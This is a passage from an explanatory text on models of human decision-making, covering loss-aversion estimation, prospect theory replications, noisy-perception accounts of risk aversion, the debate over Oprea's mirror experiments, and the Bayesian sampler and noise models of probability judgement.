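With $h = 5$, his choices fit λ = 1.5 just as well, since 20 − 1.5 × 10 − 5 = 0. A modeller who leaves $h$ out will overestimate his loss aversion. Larger bets would help distinguish the two explanations. With $40 to win and $20 to lose, he should still be undecided if λ is 2, but inclined to accept if λ is 1.5 and $h$ is 5. Over a narrow range of bets, however, the randomness in his choices hides the difference.

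Walasek and Stewart measured the problem with a parameter-recovery study. They simulated people with known parameters and checked whether the usual fitting procedure recovered those values. For simulated people with a true λ of 2.25 who answered 100 questions, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. In a second simulation, with a true λ of about 1.26, the range covered by the middle half of the estimates narrowed from 0.21 with 64 questions to 0.07 with 640. That is fairly precise, so the "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for people as consistent as these simulated ones, but few experiments ask 640 questions.

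Poor estimates can hide real relationships. Walasek and Stewart simulated small studies in which λ had a true correlation of 0.65 with a measure of brain activity. With 15 to 35 participants, the correlations they recovered ranged from −0.73 to 0.77, with a median of 0.10. Group averages are much more reliable because individual errors largely cancel out.

Hierarchical Bayesian estimation uses the group to improve the estimate for each person. It treats everyone's parameters as draws from a population and estimates the population and the individuals together. Suppose the population's λ has a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and one woman's own choices suggest a value $x$ with a typical error $e$. If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate for her is

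$$\hat\lambda = \frac{m/s^2 + x/e^2}{1/s^2 + 1/e^2}$$

Say the population has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and her choices alone give an estimate of 4. If the typical error of that estimate is 1, the combined estimate is 2.4. If she has answered enough questions to bring the error down to 0.25, it is 3.6. In practice nobody knows the population's mean and spread beforehand, so the procedure estimates them from everyone's choices at the same time. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, found that a related method made individual estimates more reliable. However, an unusual person who has answered few questions will look more ordinary than she is.

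Pooling data across people does not settle what λ means, though. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011), tested the hierarchical method on simulated and real data and found that the theory can produce loss aversion without λ. It can do so, for example, when α differs between gains and losses. If α is 0.80 for gains and 0.98 for losses, a $100 loss weighs 2.3 times as much as a $100 gain even when λ is 1. At $10, the ratio is only 1.5. Walasek and Stewart use a single α because otherwise λ would depend on whether amounts are in dollars or cents.

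In *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, Balcombe and Fraser (2025) also estimate weights that differ from those of 1992. Their hierarchical model lets the amount of randomness in people's choices differ between gambles with gains, losses or both. People chose most predictably among gains, where the weights were distorted in the same direction as in 1992, though less strongly. For losses, the weights were strongly distorted in the opposite direction. Some economists attribute such weighting to the complexity of the task rather than to attitudes towards risk, an idea the next section discusses.

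### How general are the findings?

The original results have held up well in a direct test. In 2020, a team put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little except the currency and the amounts. The pooled answers reproduced the original result for 94% of the questions. The team also compared 13 pairs of questions chosen to expose departures from expected utility theory, and 12 pairs showed the expected departure. Within single countries, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

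The weakest finding was that people switch from avoiding risk to seeking it when gains become losses. One of the question pairs testing this gave the expected result in only 16% of countries, because most people had no clear preference in either question. Prospect theory was consistent with 91% of the answers to the pairs, and expected utility theory with about 44%. But the comparison was bound to favour prospect theory, because any answers that fit expected utility theory also fit some version of prospect theory.

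The replication did not test whether loss aversion is the best explanation for people's reluctance to accept mixed gambles. Walasek and Stewart list 15 studies that used coin tosses like those above, and where a study reports an average λ, it lies between 1.15, which is barely above 1, and 2.37. Critics add that rejecting a bet also leaves things as they are. When experimenters offer "$0 for sure" as an option, many more people take the gamble than when they must accept or reject it, although the money is the same. Early studies of utility found that people overweighted very large losses but often not small ones, which suggests that the size of the stakes matters.

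The range of bets may also matter. In 2015, Walasek and Stewart reported that they could make loss aversion disappear and even reverse by changing the gains and losses that people saw during the experiment. André and de Langhe replied that varying the ranges biases the estimate of λ, so the reversal need not reflect a change in how people feel about losses. In *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018), Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues found that directing people's attention to the gains or the losses shifted their estimated λ. It seems that many people reject bets that favour them, but that λ is not a fixed trait that a modeller can carry from one situation to another.

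### When the odds are unknown

Outside the laboratory, people seldom know the exact odds. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist, showed in 1961 that not knowing them affects people's choices in a way that no set of probabilities can explain. One urn contains equal numbers of red and green balls, and another contains red and green balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think that red has a probability below one half in the second. If she also prefers the first urn when green wins, she must think the same of green, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

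Cumulative prospect theory can represent a preference for known odds because it attaches weights directly to events, without first assigning them probabilities. With the median parameters, winning a $100 bet on the known urn has a weight of 0.42, which makes the bet worth $37. If red and green in the unknown urn each have a weight of 0.35, the same bet on either colour is worth $30, so the bettor would give up $7 to know the odds.

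The weights can also depend on where the uncertainty comes from. Heath and Tversky found that people often prefer betting on their own area of expertise, where the odds are vague, to betting on a matched game of chance with clear odds. A separate weighting function for each source of uncertainty can explain this preference, which a dislike of vagueness cannot. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues point out in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* that such models require people to value the money itself in the same way whether or not they know the odds.

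Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether the distortion near certainty carries over to real events. They asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The sure $25,000 was chosen by 68%. The second problem was identical except that neither option paid anything if the change was below 30, and 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000.

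Under expected utility theory, a payment that is the same in both options cannot affect the choice between them, whatever the managers believed about the index. Yet 53% of them switched in this way. Prospect theory explains the switch because a small drop in the chance of being paid reduces the payment's weight more when the payment was certain than when it was already uncertain.

### When people learn the odds by experience

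The gambles so far came with a description, though not always with the odds. People often learn instead by trying something repeatedly, as a driver learns about a road. They then tend to choose as if rare events mattered less than they should, while people who read the odds choose as if rare events mattered more than they should. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

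Part of the gap comes from small samples. Someone who tries a gamble with a 5% chance of a prize ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the prize. If she never sees it, she may reasonably conclude that the gamble isn't worth much, and her weights could still be accurate for what she has seen. A modeller therefore has to compare her choices with the outcomes she saw before attributing anything to distorted weights. Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig analysed both kinds of choice with a hierarchical version of prospect theory, which makes it possible to test whether the parameters differ between the two.

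A person might also price a 5% chance of $100 above $5 without distorting the probability, simply because she likes gambles with a small chance of a large prize, just as she might like or dislike variable outcomes in general. In *Nonlinear decision weights or moment-based preferences*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig compare models of this kind with prospect theory, using gambles that people read about and gambles that they sampled. Because both explanations predict a price above $5, telling them apart requires gambles that vary the size of the rare prize separately from its probability.

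## Imprecise perception of numbers

Prospect theory describes the shapes of people's values and decision weights but does not explain what causes them. One explanation is representational noise, which is randomness in how the mind registers a quantity before valuing it. The idea comes from research on perception, and *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) applies it to sums of money.

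When people glance at two clouds of dots and pick the one with more dots, their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers, so 10 against 12 is about as hard as 50 against 60. They also tend to overestimate small numbers of dots and underestimate large ones, and what counts as small depends on the range of numbers in the experiment. Written numbers seem to leave a similarly rough impression. For example, when people estimate the prices of products, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the price, although they originally learned the prices as exact figures. Khaw and colleagues think that people who face a gamble often skip the arithmetic and compare rough impressions of size, though they do not think that anyone confuses a sure $20 with a sure $22.

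### From noisy impressions to caution

Suppose a woman chooses between a sure amount $C$ and a gamble that pays $X$ with a known probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Each amount leaves an impression equal to its logarithm plus a random error:

$$r_X = \log X + \varepsilon_X, \qquad r_C = \log C + \varepsilon_C$$

The errors are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation ν. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a given size changes small and large amounts by the same percentage, which fits the evidence from the dots.

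She also has a prior about the amounts she is likely to meet. In the model their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and Bayes' rule gives her best estimate of the payoff:

$$E[X \mid r_X] = e^{a + b r_X}, \qquad b = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

Here $a$ is the same constant for both amounts, and $b$ is the share of the variance in her impressions that comes from real differences between amounts. When $b$ is low, her impressions are mostly noise, so she does well to rely on her prior.

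If σ is 0.35 and ν is 0.175, $b$ is 0.8. Suppose her prior is centred on $20. When she happens to register the payoffs without error, she estimates a $40 payoff at about $35 and a $10 payoff at about $12. The larger payoff is four times the smaller but seems only about three times as large. Her estimates are biased, but she would make larger errors on average if she didn't adjust her impressions towards her prior.

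She takes the gamble if $p$ times her estimate of $X$ exceeds her estimate of $C$. Taking logarithms, the constant $a$ cancels and the condition becomes

$$r_X - r_C > \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{1}{p}$$

The left-hand side varies around $\log(X/C)$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\nu$, so she gambles with probability

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\log(X/C) - \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{1}{p}}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right)$$

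where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half when the fraction is zero, which happens when

$$\frac{X}{C} = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/b}$$

For $p$ = 0.58 and $b$ = 0.8, this ratio is 1.98. Someone who maximised her expected winnings would need a ratio of only 1/0.58, or 1.72. If the sure amount is $10, the woman therefore accepts the gamble half the time when the prize is $19.76, although the gamble would have the higher expected value at any prize above $17.24. She accepts it only 29% of the time when the prize is $17.24, and 83% of the time when it is $25.

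If her noise doubles, $b$ falls to 0.5, the required ratio rises to 2.97, and she accepts the $25 prize only 36% of the time. This noise makes her choices both more erratic and more cautious, whereas the choice noise in the softmax rule does not move the point of indifference.

She is cautious because shrinkage narrows the gap between the large prize and the small sure amount. With losses, the same shrinkage makes the larger loss seem less bad, so 71% of the time she would choose a 58% chance of losing $17.24 over a sure loss of $10. This matches prospect theory's switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. The model produces loss aversion only if her priors for gains and losses differ, and Khaw and colleagues leave open whether the necessary priors are reasonable.

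The model also explains why people are cautious about small sums. At $b$ = 0.8, the gamble's expected value must exceed the sure amount by 15% whether the stakes are cents or dollars. In expected utility theory, the required premium shrinks almost to zero for small bets because a few dollars barely change a person's wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under this theory, anyone who turned down small favourable bets would also have to turn down extremely favourable large ones.

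### Testing the model

Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each between a sure amount of money and a gamble. The gamble always had a 0.58 probability of paying a prize. The sure amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times as large. The experimenters used awkward numbers to discourage exact calculation. They repeated each problem several times in random order to measure how often a student accepted the gamble.

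The model predicts that how often students take the gamble depends only on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. This was nearly true. For 19 of the 20 students, a single curve for all sure amounts did better than a separate curve for each, in a comparison that penalized extra parameters and tested predictions of choices left out of the fitting. The main exception was at the highest sure amount, where students took good gambles less often than the model predicts.

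The model also outperformed a version of expected utility theory with curved utility and random choice errors. With separate parameters for each student, the data favoured the model over its closest rival by a factor of more than 10²⁶. This factor is so large because it multiplies small advantages over thousands of choices. On choices left out of the fitting, the model assigned the students' actual choices only about half a percent more probability per choice than the rival did.

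One person's curve cannot show that noise causes her caution. The model's two parameters can fit any slope together with any indifference ratio above 1.72. Someone who valued money at $X^b$, with random error in the logarithm of each option's value, would make identical choices, so $b$ plays the same role as the exponent α in prospect theory.

Better evidence comes from comparing people. The students whose choices were more erratic were generally more cautious too. Garcia and colleagues replicated this, and found that people's errors when comparing quantities at a glance in a separate task predicted both how erratic and how cautious their choices were. Gerhardt and colleagues found that people appeared more averse to risk when they had to do another mental task at the same time. Theories with separate parameters for taste and noise can fit these findings but don't predict them.

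The 15% premium is unlikely to hold everywhere. Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious when the stakes rose to hundreds of real dollars, where ordinary diminishing utility may play a part. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, a later experiment, Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people how much they would pay for a gamble instead of offering them a choice. The stakes affected both the size of the premium and whether people avoided or sought risk. The economists still attribute these departures to noise, but also model how people adapt their bids to it.

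### When the range changes

In the model so far, ν is fixed. According to the theory of efficient coding, a mind with limited precision should devote it to the values it expects to meet. When payoffs vary over a narrow range, the same precision is spread over fewer values, so nearby amounts become easier to tell apart. Suppose ν shrinks in proportion to σ. Someone with ν = 0.175 who glances at clouds of 20 and 22 dots picks the larger one 65% of the time. After she adapts to half the range, her ν falls to 0.0875 and she picks it 78% of the time.

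Frydman and Jin tested this in 2019 by changing the range of numbers in an experiment. Khaw and colleagues report that with a smaller range, people could correctly compare numbers that were closer together. Their choices between gambles were also less random when the range of payoffs was smaller. If people were just misreading digits, the range should make no difference. The basic model with a fixed ν does not explain the result either, because a narrower prior lowers $b$, which makes people more cautious but no better at telling two amounts apart.

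Noise estimated from one set of bets may therefore not apply to another. A driver may likewise judge travel times more precisely on a commute that always takes 20 to 30 minutes than on one that takes between 20 minutes and two hours.

### Uncertainty about one's own answer

Probabilities can leave noisy impressions too. Suppose a person registers the odds imprecisely and shrinks them towards an even chance. When the noise and the spread of her prior are both small, the weight $w$ she gives a probability $p$ is approximately

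$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d}$$

where $d$, like $b$, is the share of variance due to real differences. If $d$ is 0.6, she treats a 5% chance as 15% and a 95% chance as 85%. This is close to the pattern that prospect theory describes with its weighting function.

People may be partly aware of this imprecision. Someone can know that a gamble has a 30% chance of paying $150 and still be unsure what it is worth to her. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) define cognitive uncertainty as a person's doubt about which decision would be best for her, as distinct from her uncertainty about whether the gamble will pay. Researchers measure it by asking people, for example, how likely they think it is that they chose something other than their best option.

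In Enke and Graeber's account, someone who is unsure mixes her own assessment with a mental default. If the default is 50% and she gives it a quarter of the weight, she treats a 30% chance as 35% and a 90% chance as 80%. They illustrate the default with Barack Obama, who called it a coin flip when intelligence officers put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound at anywhere from 30% to 95%.

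Enke and Graeber found that people who reported more cognitive uncertainty responded less to differences in probability. This held for gambles with known and unknown odds, for belief updating and for survey forecasts. Enke and Graeber also manipulated both people's uncertainty and the default that answers are pulled towards, so their evidence is causal as well as correlational. A constant pull towards 50% would only flatten the line relating responses to probabilities. But reported uncertainty varies with the probability, and if people are more certain near 0% and 100%, the line bends into the curve of prospect theory.

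The measure of cognitive uncertainty gives a modeller information about noise that the choices alone may not contain, as response times do. It does not show that a particular choice was a mistake, since a person may hesitate because two options are about equally good. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* acknowledges that this should have been clearer, and says that cognitive uncertainty was meant to identify choices as mistakes only where independent methods agreed.

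### Gambles with the risk removed

One such method is to remove the risk and see whether the errors remain. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one problem, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, the participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant received the total in the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Because the mirror involves no risk, a participant's attitude to risk cannot justify valuing it at any other amount.

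The noisy-number models predict errors in both versions because no part of them depends on risk. In the choice rule above, $p$ could also be the share of boxes that hold money.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by filling in lists of choices between the boxes and various sure amounts. On average they overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and did the reverse for losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one version tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62, and only 14% showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

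Oprea suspects that people settle for a rough valuation to avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly. Harder arithmetic does not seem to explain the pattern, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. The pattern was stronger in people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers or reported more cognitive uncertainty. With university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker overall, and it was 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

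### Had people understood the task?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attribute the similarity between valuations of mirrors and lotteries to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

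The blog Data Colada found that about 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent values, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among participants who had answered every comprehension question correctly, 12.4% still did so. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms*, a comment, applied a similar test to the mirrors and found that 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25.

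Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory describes. Suppose four people in five value every mirror correctly and the fifth picks a number at random between $0 and $25. The average value of a mirror worth $2.50 is then $4.50, and that of a mirror worth $22.50 is $20.50. The group seems to overweight small proportions and underweight large ones, although no individual does so systematically and the medians remain correct. Banki and colleagues argue that careless answers can also produce the correlation between the two versions, because a person who is careless about mirrors is probably careless about lotteries too.

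Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each error before continuing, and the error rate on the mirror questions that tested for confusion with lotteries fell by more than half from the first to the last. The average errors in mirrors and the correlation with lotteries remained after he excluded everyone who had made a mistake. Among the remaining participants, about three quarters of the deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

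Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defends the medians, most of which did not change when he resampled the data. Only 3% of participants gave the mirror with ten full boxes a value close to the average. He considers the share of people who show each behaviour more informative than the median or the average.

Oprea's figure of three quarters cannot settle the matter, since random answers are skewed in the same direction. On a scale from $0 to $25, nine out of ten random values for a $2.50 mirror are too high. Oprea accepts that noise may produce his results, but he counts noisy and middle-of-the-scale answers among the shortcuts that complexity causes, while his critics call them measurement error. Whether such answers were equally common in earlier, simpler experiments matters more than what they are called, and the rates of incoherent answers suggest that they were not.

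Direct choices between two options avoid the problem, because random answers pull the results towards 50:50 instead of towards prospect theory's predictions. The evidence from such choices conflicts. According to Data Colada, George Wu found that people choosing between lotteries and sure amounts took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically, and notes that few participants gave incoherent answers.

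The exchange gives good reason to distrust estimates of prospect theory based on average prices, since inattention alone can produce the fourfold pattern. It does not show that the pattern is mostly a mistake among people who understand the task. Even when people value mirrors correctly, their lottery values may not express a taste for or against risk. An attentive person can work out the right value of a mirror, whereas valuing a lottery requires her to decide how much the risk matters to her. Risk can also make a problem harder. When Martinez-Marquina and colleagues removed it from a bidding task, the share of people who bid too much fell by 20 percentage points.

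This criticism applies less to the evidence from Khaw and colleagues' experiment. If a student sometimes chose between the two options by tossing a coin, her choices would look more random, but the prize she accepted half the time would stay the same. Coin-tossing therefore cannot explain why that prize was usually higher than a risk-neutral person would require.

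## Judging probabilities from a few mental samples

A driver wondering whether the motorway will be clear tonight can only think of evenings she remembers or can imagine. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) treat each of these evenings as a random sample from what she knows, and ask how she should turn a few samples into a probability.

Sampling already explains some errors, because some cases come to mind more easily than others. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing" because those words are easier to think of, even though every one of them also has "n" in sixth place.

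### From samples to an estimate

With only a few samples, the obvious method of reporting the share in which the event happened can produce extreme probabilities. Someone who recalls a single evening, when the motorway was clear, would have to say that it is certain to be clear. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be almost sure of coming within 0.02 of the true probability.

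In the Bayesian sampler, the person also has a prior about the probability itself. If the event happened in $k$ of $N$ samples, her estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{k + b}{N + 2b}$$

where $b$ is the weight of the prior. The effect is the same as adding $b$ imaginary successes and $b$ imaginary failures to the real samples. At $b$ = 1, she starts out thinking that all probabilities are equally plausible. A smaller $b$ means that she expects most probabilities to be close to 0 or 1. If the true probability is $P$, her average estimate is

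$$E[\hat{P}] = \frac{N}{N+2b}\,P + \frac{b}{N+2b}$$

Suppose the motorway is clear on 90% of evenings, and she draws five samples with $b = 1$. On average 4.5 of them are clear, so her average estimate is 5.5/7, or 0.79. Even if all five are clear, she says only 0.86. Psychologists use the term "conservatism" for this avoidance of extreme probabilities.

The adjustment makes her more accurate overall. If all probabilities are equally common, five samples give an average squared error of 0.033 without the prior and 0.024 with it. But the prior helps only when the true probability is between about 0.13 and 0.87. At 0.9, for example, it raises the error from 0.018 to 0.022. A good $b$ therefore depends on which probabilities people meet. Zhu and colleagues estimated how common different probabilities are from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in a large collection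 of British English, and arrived at $b$ = 0.27.

### Noise instead of a prior

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain conservatism without a prior. In their model, a person counts the remembered episodes in which an event happened, but misreads each episode with probability $d$. She may count a clear evening as a jam or a jam as a clear evening. Her average estimate is

$$E[\hat{P}] = (1-2d)\,P + d$$

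When most evenings are clear, she has more clear evenings to misread than jams, so the errors lower her estimate of the chance of a clear evening. At $d$ = 1/7, she judges a true 0.9 to be 0.79 on average, as in the example above. The two models give the same average whenever $d = b/(N+2b)$, but they differ in where the uncertainty comes from. In the noise model, it comes from misreading samples, which is called representational noise. In the Bayesian sampler, she reads her samples correctly and allows for having so few.

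Both models also predict that the parts of an event will together seem more likely than the whole. If one of four equally likely outcomes must happen, then at $d$ = 1/7 people will judge each to have a probability of 0.32 on average, so the four judgements will add up to 1.29. With two outcomes, the errors cancel and the judgements add up to 1. Experiments have found both results.

### The conjunction fallacy

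In the Linda problem, most people think "bank teller and active feminist" is more likely than "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman attributed this conjunction fallacy to resemblance, because Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. But people also make the same error when asked about imaginary aliens, which they have no typical picture of, or about two unrelated people.

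Random variation alone can produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a random day has a 20% chance of rain and a 15% chance of both rain and wind. A person who judges each probability from a separate set of five samples will rate the combination as more likely than rain 26% of the time. The error is more likely when the two true probabilities are close, and experiments show the same tendency.

If both judgements are equally noisy, the rate of conjunction errors in the model cannot exceed 50%, but it was above 80% in some of Tversky and Kahneman's tests. Costello and Watts reply that features of the Linda problem inflate the figure. It falls to between 10% and 50% when experimenters ask people to bet, or add "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option.

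Both models can also produce rates above 50% with an extra assumption. Costello and Watts later added more noise for combined events, while Zhu and colleagues suppose that people draw fewer samples for them because each sample takes longer to check. In the example, the rate rises to 50% with three samples for the combination and to 78% with one. With one sample, the prior has so much weight that the average judgement is 0.38 for rain and wind, compared with 0.29 for rain.

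People commit the fallacy more often when they choose between the two statements than when they estimate each probability. This is hard to explain by sampling, because someone making a choice could use the same samples for both statements, and then she would never commit the fallacy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples and so have to draw new ones.

### Errors that cancel

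The laws of probability require that

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Noise distorts all four judgements, but if $d$ is the same for each, two of the distortions are added and two subtracted, so on average they cancel. Costello and Watts tested this with 83 people, who judged the chances of 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, but the sum averaged only 0.66 on a scale where certainty is 100.

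The results of a second experiment, with 66 people, fit the prediction less closely. The same sum averaged −3.90, and another sum that should be zero averaged 3.82. Each average is about three standard errors from zero if we treat all the answers as independent. Costello and Watts pool the two sums to get −0.01, which hides these deviations. Extra noise for combined events would explain a negative value when the two events are fairly unlikely.

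Other combinations leave some noise uncancelled. For example, the probabilities of "rainy and windy" and "rainy and not windy" should add up to that of "rainy", but under the noise model they exceed it by $d$. In four combinations of this type, the average excess was between 22.5 and 26.5. In two combinations where the model predicts an excess of $2d$, it averaged 50.7, about twice as much.

These values imply that $d$ is about 0.25. In the Bayesian sampler with $b$ = 1, this means two samples per question. With the $b$ of 0.27 estimated from language, $d$ cannot exceed 0.18, even with a single sample. That prior therefore does not fit these data if people draw the same number of samples for every question.

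A simple averaging rule can produce such exact cancellation, although Costello and Watts argue that mental shortcuts could not, because it requires the laws of probability. Suppose people judge "A and B" by weighting the less likely event 70% and the more likely one 30%, and reverse the weights for "A or B". If rain has a probability of 0.6 and wind 0.4, they judge "and" to be 0.46 and "or" to be 0.54. These add up to 1, as do 0.6 and 0.4, so the first sum is zero. If people also judge "not windy" by subtracting the probability of "windy" from 1, the rule makes the four leftover sums equal and the other two exactly twice as large.

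Better evidence against averaging comes from how often people commit the fallacy. An averaging rule predicts that they will commit it at least half the time for every pair of events, but for some pairs they commit it much less often. Costello and Watts also found that people with a higher estimated $d$ committed the fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57, whereas a leading averaging model predicts the opposite. Part of this correlation is automatic, because giving high probabilities to combined events raises both a person's estimated $d$ and their number of fallacies.

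### Noise or a prior?

The two models differ on how people judge conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice given frost. In the noise model, a person counts the episodes she reads as both icy and frosty and divides by the number she reads as frosty. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only frosty days and estimates the chance of ice as she would any other probability.

Suppose ice and frost each have a probability of 0.1, and 80% of frosty days are icy. By a law of probability, the chance of ice is the average of its chances on frosty and frost-free days, weighted by how likely each kind of day is. Under the noise model, people's average judgements obey this law. Under the Bayesian sampler with five samples and $b$ = 1, their average judgements of frost, and of ice on each kind of day, imply a 28% chance of ice, but their direct judgements of ice average 21%.

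Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about two pairs of closely related weather descriptions: "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". They checked four laws of this kind for each pair. The noise model predicts no deviations, while the sampler predicts positive ones for the unlikely pair and negative ones for the likely pair. Seven of the eight results deviated in the direction the sampler predicts. In another experiment, with 84 people and less closely related events, these laws could not distinguish between the models.

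The sampler also fitted average judgements better for 40 of the 59 people and 52 of the 84. When Zhu and colleagues fitted every individual answer, the sampler did better only if they assumed small samples. When they allowed larger samples, the noise model did as well as the sampler in one experiment and better in the other. If the noise model treated conditional probabilities as the sampler does, the two models would make identical average predictions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people handle conditional questions than about whether they have a prior or misread their memories.

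The spread of repeated answers may help distinguish the sampler from the original noise model. The sampler predicts that answers vary most for probabilities near 0.5. With five samples and $b$ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.16 for a true probability of 0.5 and 0.10 for 0.9. In the original noise model, the person counts every episode in memory, and the spread is the same for all probabilities. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that language models' judgements resemble people's in how their spread changes with probability and in other respects, so the pattern does not require a human memory.

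Successive thoughts are also not independent. When people name animals, for example, they tend to list related ones together. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) build this dependence into a successor model, which they also apply to confidence and response times.

### How many samples are worth the effort?

Resource rationality offers a way to derive the number of samples instead of assuming it. Lieder and Griffiths define the best mental procedure as the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the cost of using it:

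$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\big(E[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - E[\text{cost} \mid h]\big)$$

$H$ is the set of procedures the person's mind can carry out, and the cost is what she could have done with the same time and mental effort.

Suppose a wrong estimate costs the driver $100 times the square of her error, so that missing by 0.1 costs $1, and each sample takes 35 cents' worth of her time. If all probabilities are equally common and $b$ = 1, her expected loss from errors is $100/(6(N+2))$ dollars. The fifth sample reduces this loss by about 40 cents and the sixth would reduce it by about 30, so she should stop at five. If the stakes were ten times as high, she should draw 20, and her average estimate of a true probability of 0.9 would rise from 0.79 to 0.86.

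Vul and colleagues found that even one sample can be enough for someone who makes many decisions in a row by imagining the outcomes. In their analysis, a single sample is best if carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as imagining it. If an option succeeds 70% of the time, a person who decides this way chooses it about 70% of the time, although she would win more by always choosing it. People often match their choices to the odds like this in experiments, and they choose the better option more consistently when the rewards are larger.

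### Anchors and extreme events

Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. This is anchoring, in which a starting number pulls a later estimate towards it. The usual explanation is that people adjust from the starting number but stop too soon.

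Stopping early can be worthwhile if each adjustment takes effort. Suppose a person starts 30 points from the answer she would reach with unlimited thought, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining gap. The first adjustment brings her 6 points closer, and the sixth would bring her just under 2 points closer. If the effort of one adjustment is as bad for her as 2 points of error, she should make five adjustments and stop about 10 points short. If it is half as bad, she should stop about 4 points short.

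In a model by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, a person starts from an anchor and adjusts her estimate through random proposals, which she accepts or rejects. With enough adjustments, her estimates would follow Bayes' rule. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects are consistent with people choosing a sensible number of adjustments. The model implies that anchoring should shrink when errors matter more and grow when time is more valuable.

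They similarly explain why people think so much about the best and worst possible outcomes, which may contribute to fear of flying and buying lottery tickets. The recommended method in statistical theory for estimating an average from a few samples is to draw each outcome in proportion to its probability times its distance from the average, then give the over-sampled outcomes less weight.

For the driver in our first example, the motorway takes 20 minutes on 80% of evenings and 50 minutes on the rest, an average of 26. Clear evenings differ from the average by 6 minutes and jams by 24. Multiplying each difference by its probability gives equal results (0.8 × 6 = 0.2 × 24), so she should imagine a jam half the time. With two samples and the recommended weights, her estimate of the motorway's average is 20, 26 or 50 minutes, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. She therefore prefers the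 motorway to the 28-minute back road 75% of the time. If she sampled jams only as often as they happen, she would prefer the motorway 64% of the time with two samples.

Her decision is better, but her estimates are now biased, averaging 30.5 minutes. She may also overestimate how common jams are if she judges by how often they come to mind. To know which outcomes to over-sample, she needs a rough idea of the average and the probabilities in advance.

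### Updating beliefs with limited computation

People also revise their beliefs too little. In the urn example, drawing 12 red balls and 8 white ones should raise the probability of the mostly red urn from 50% to 94%, but people typically give a lower figure. *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025) attributes this to the computation needed to take in new evidence.

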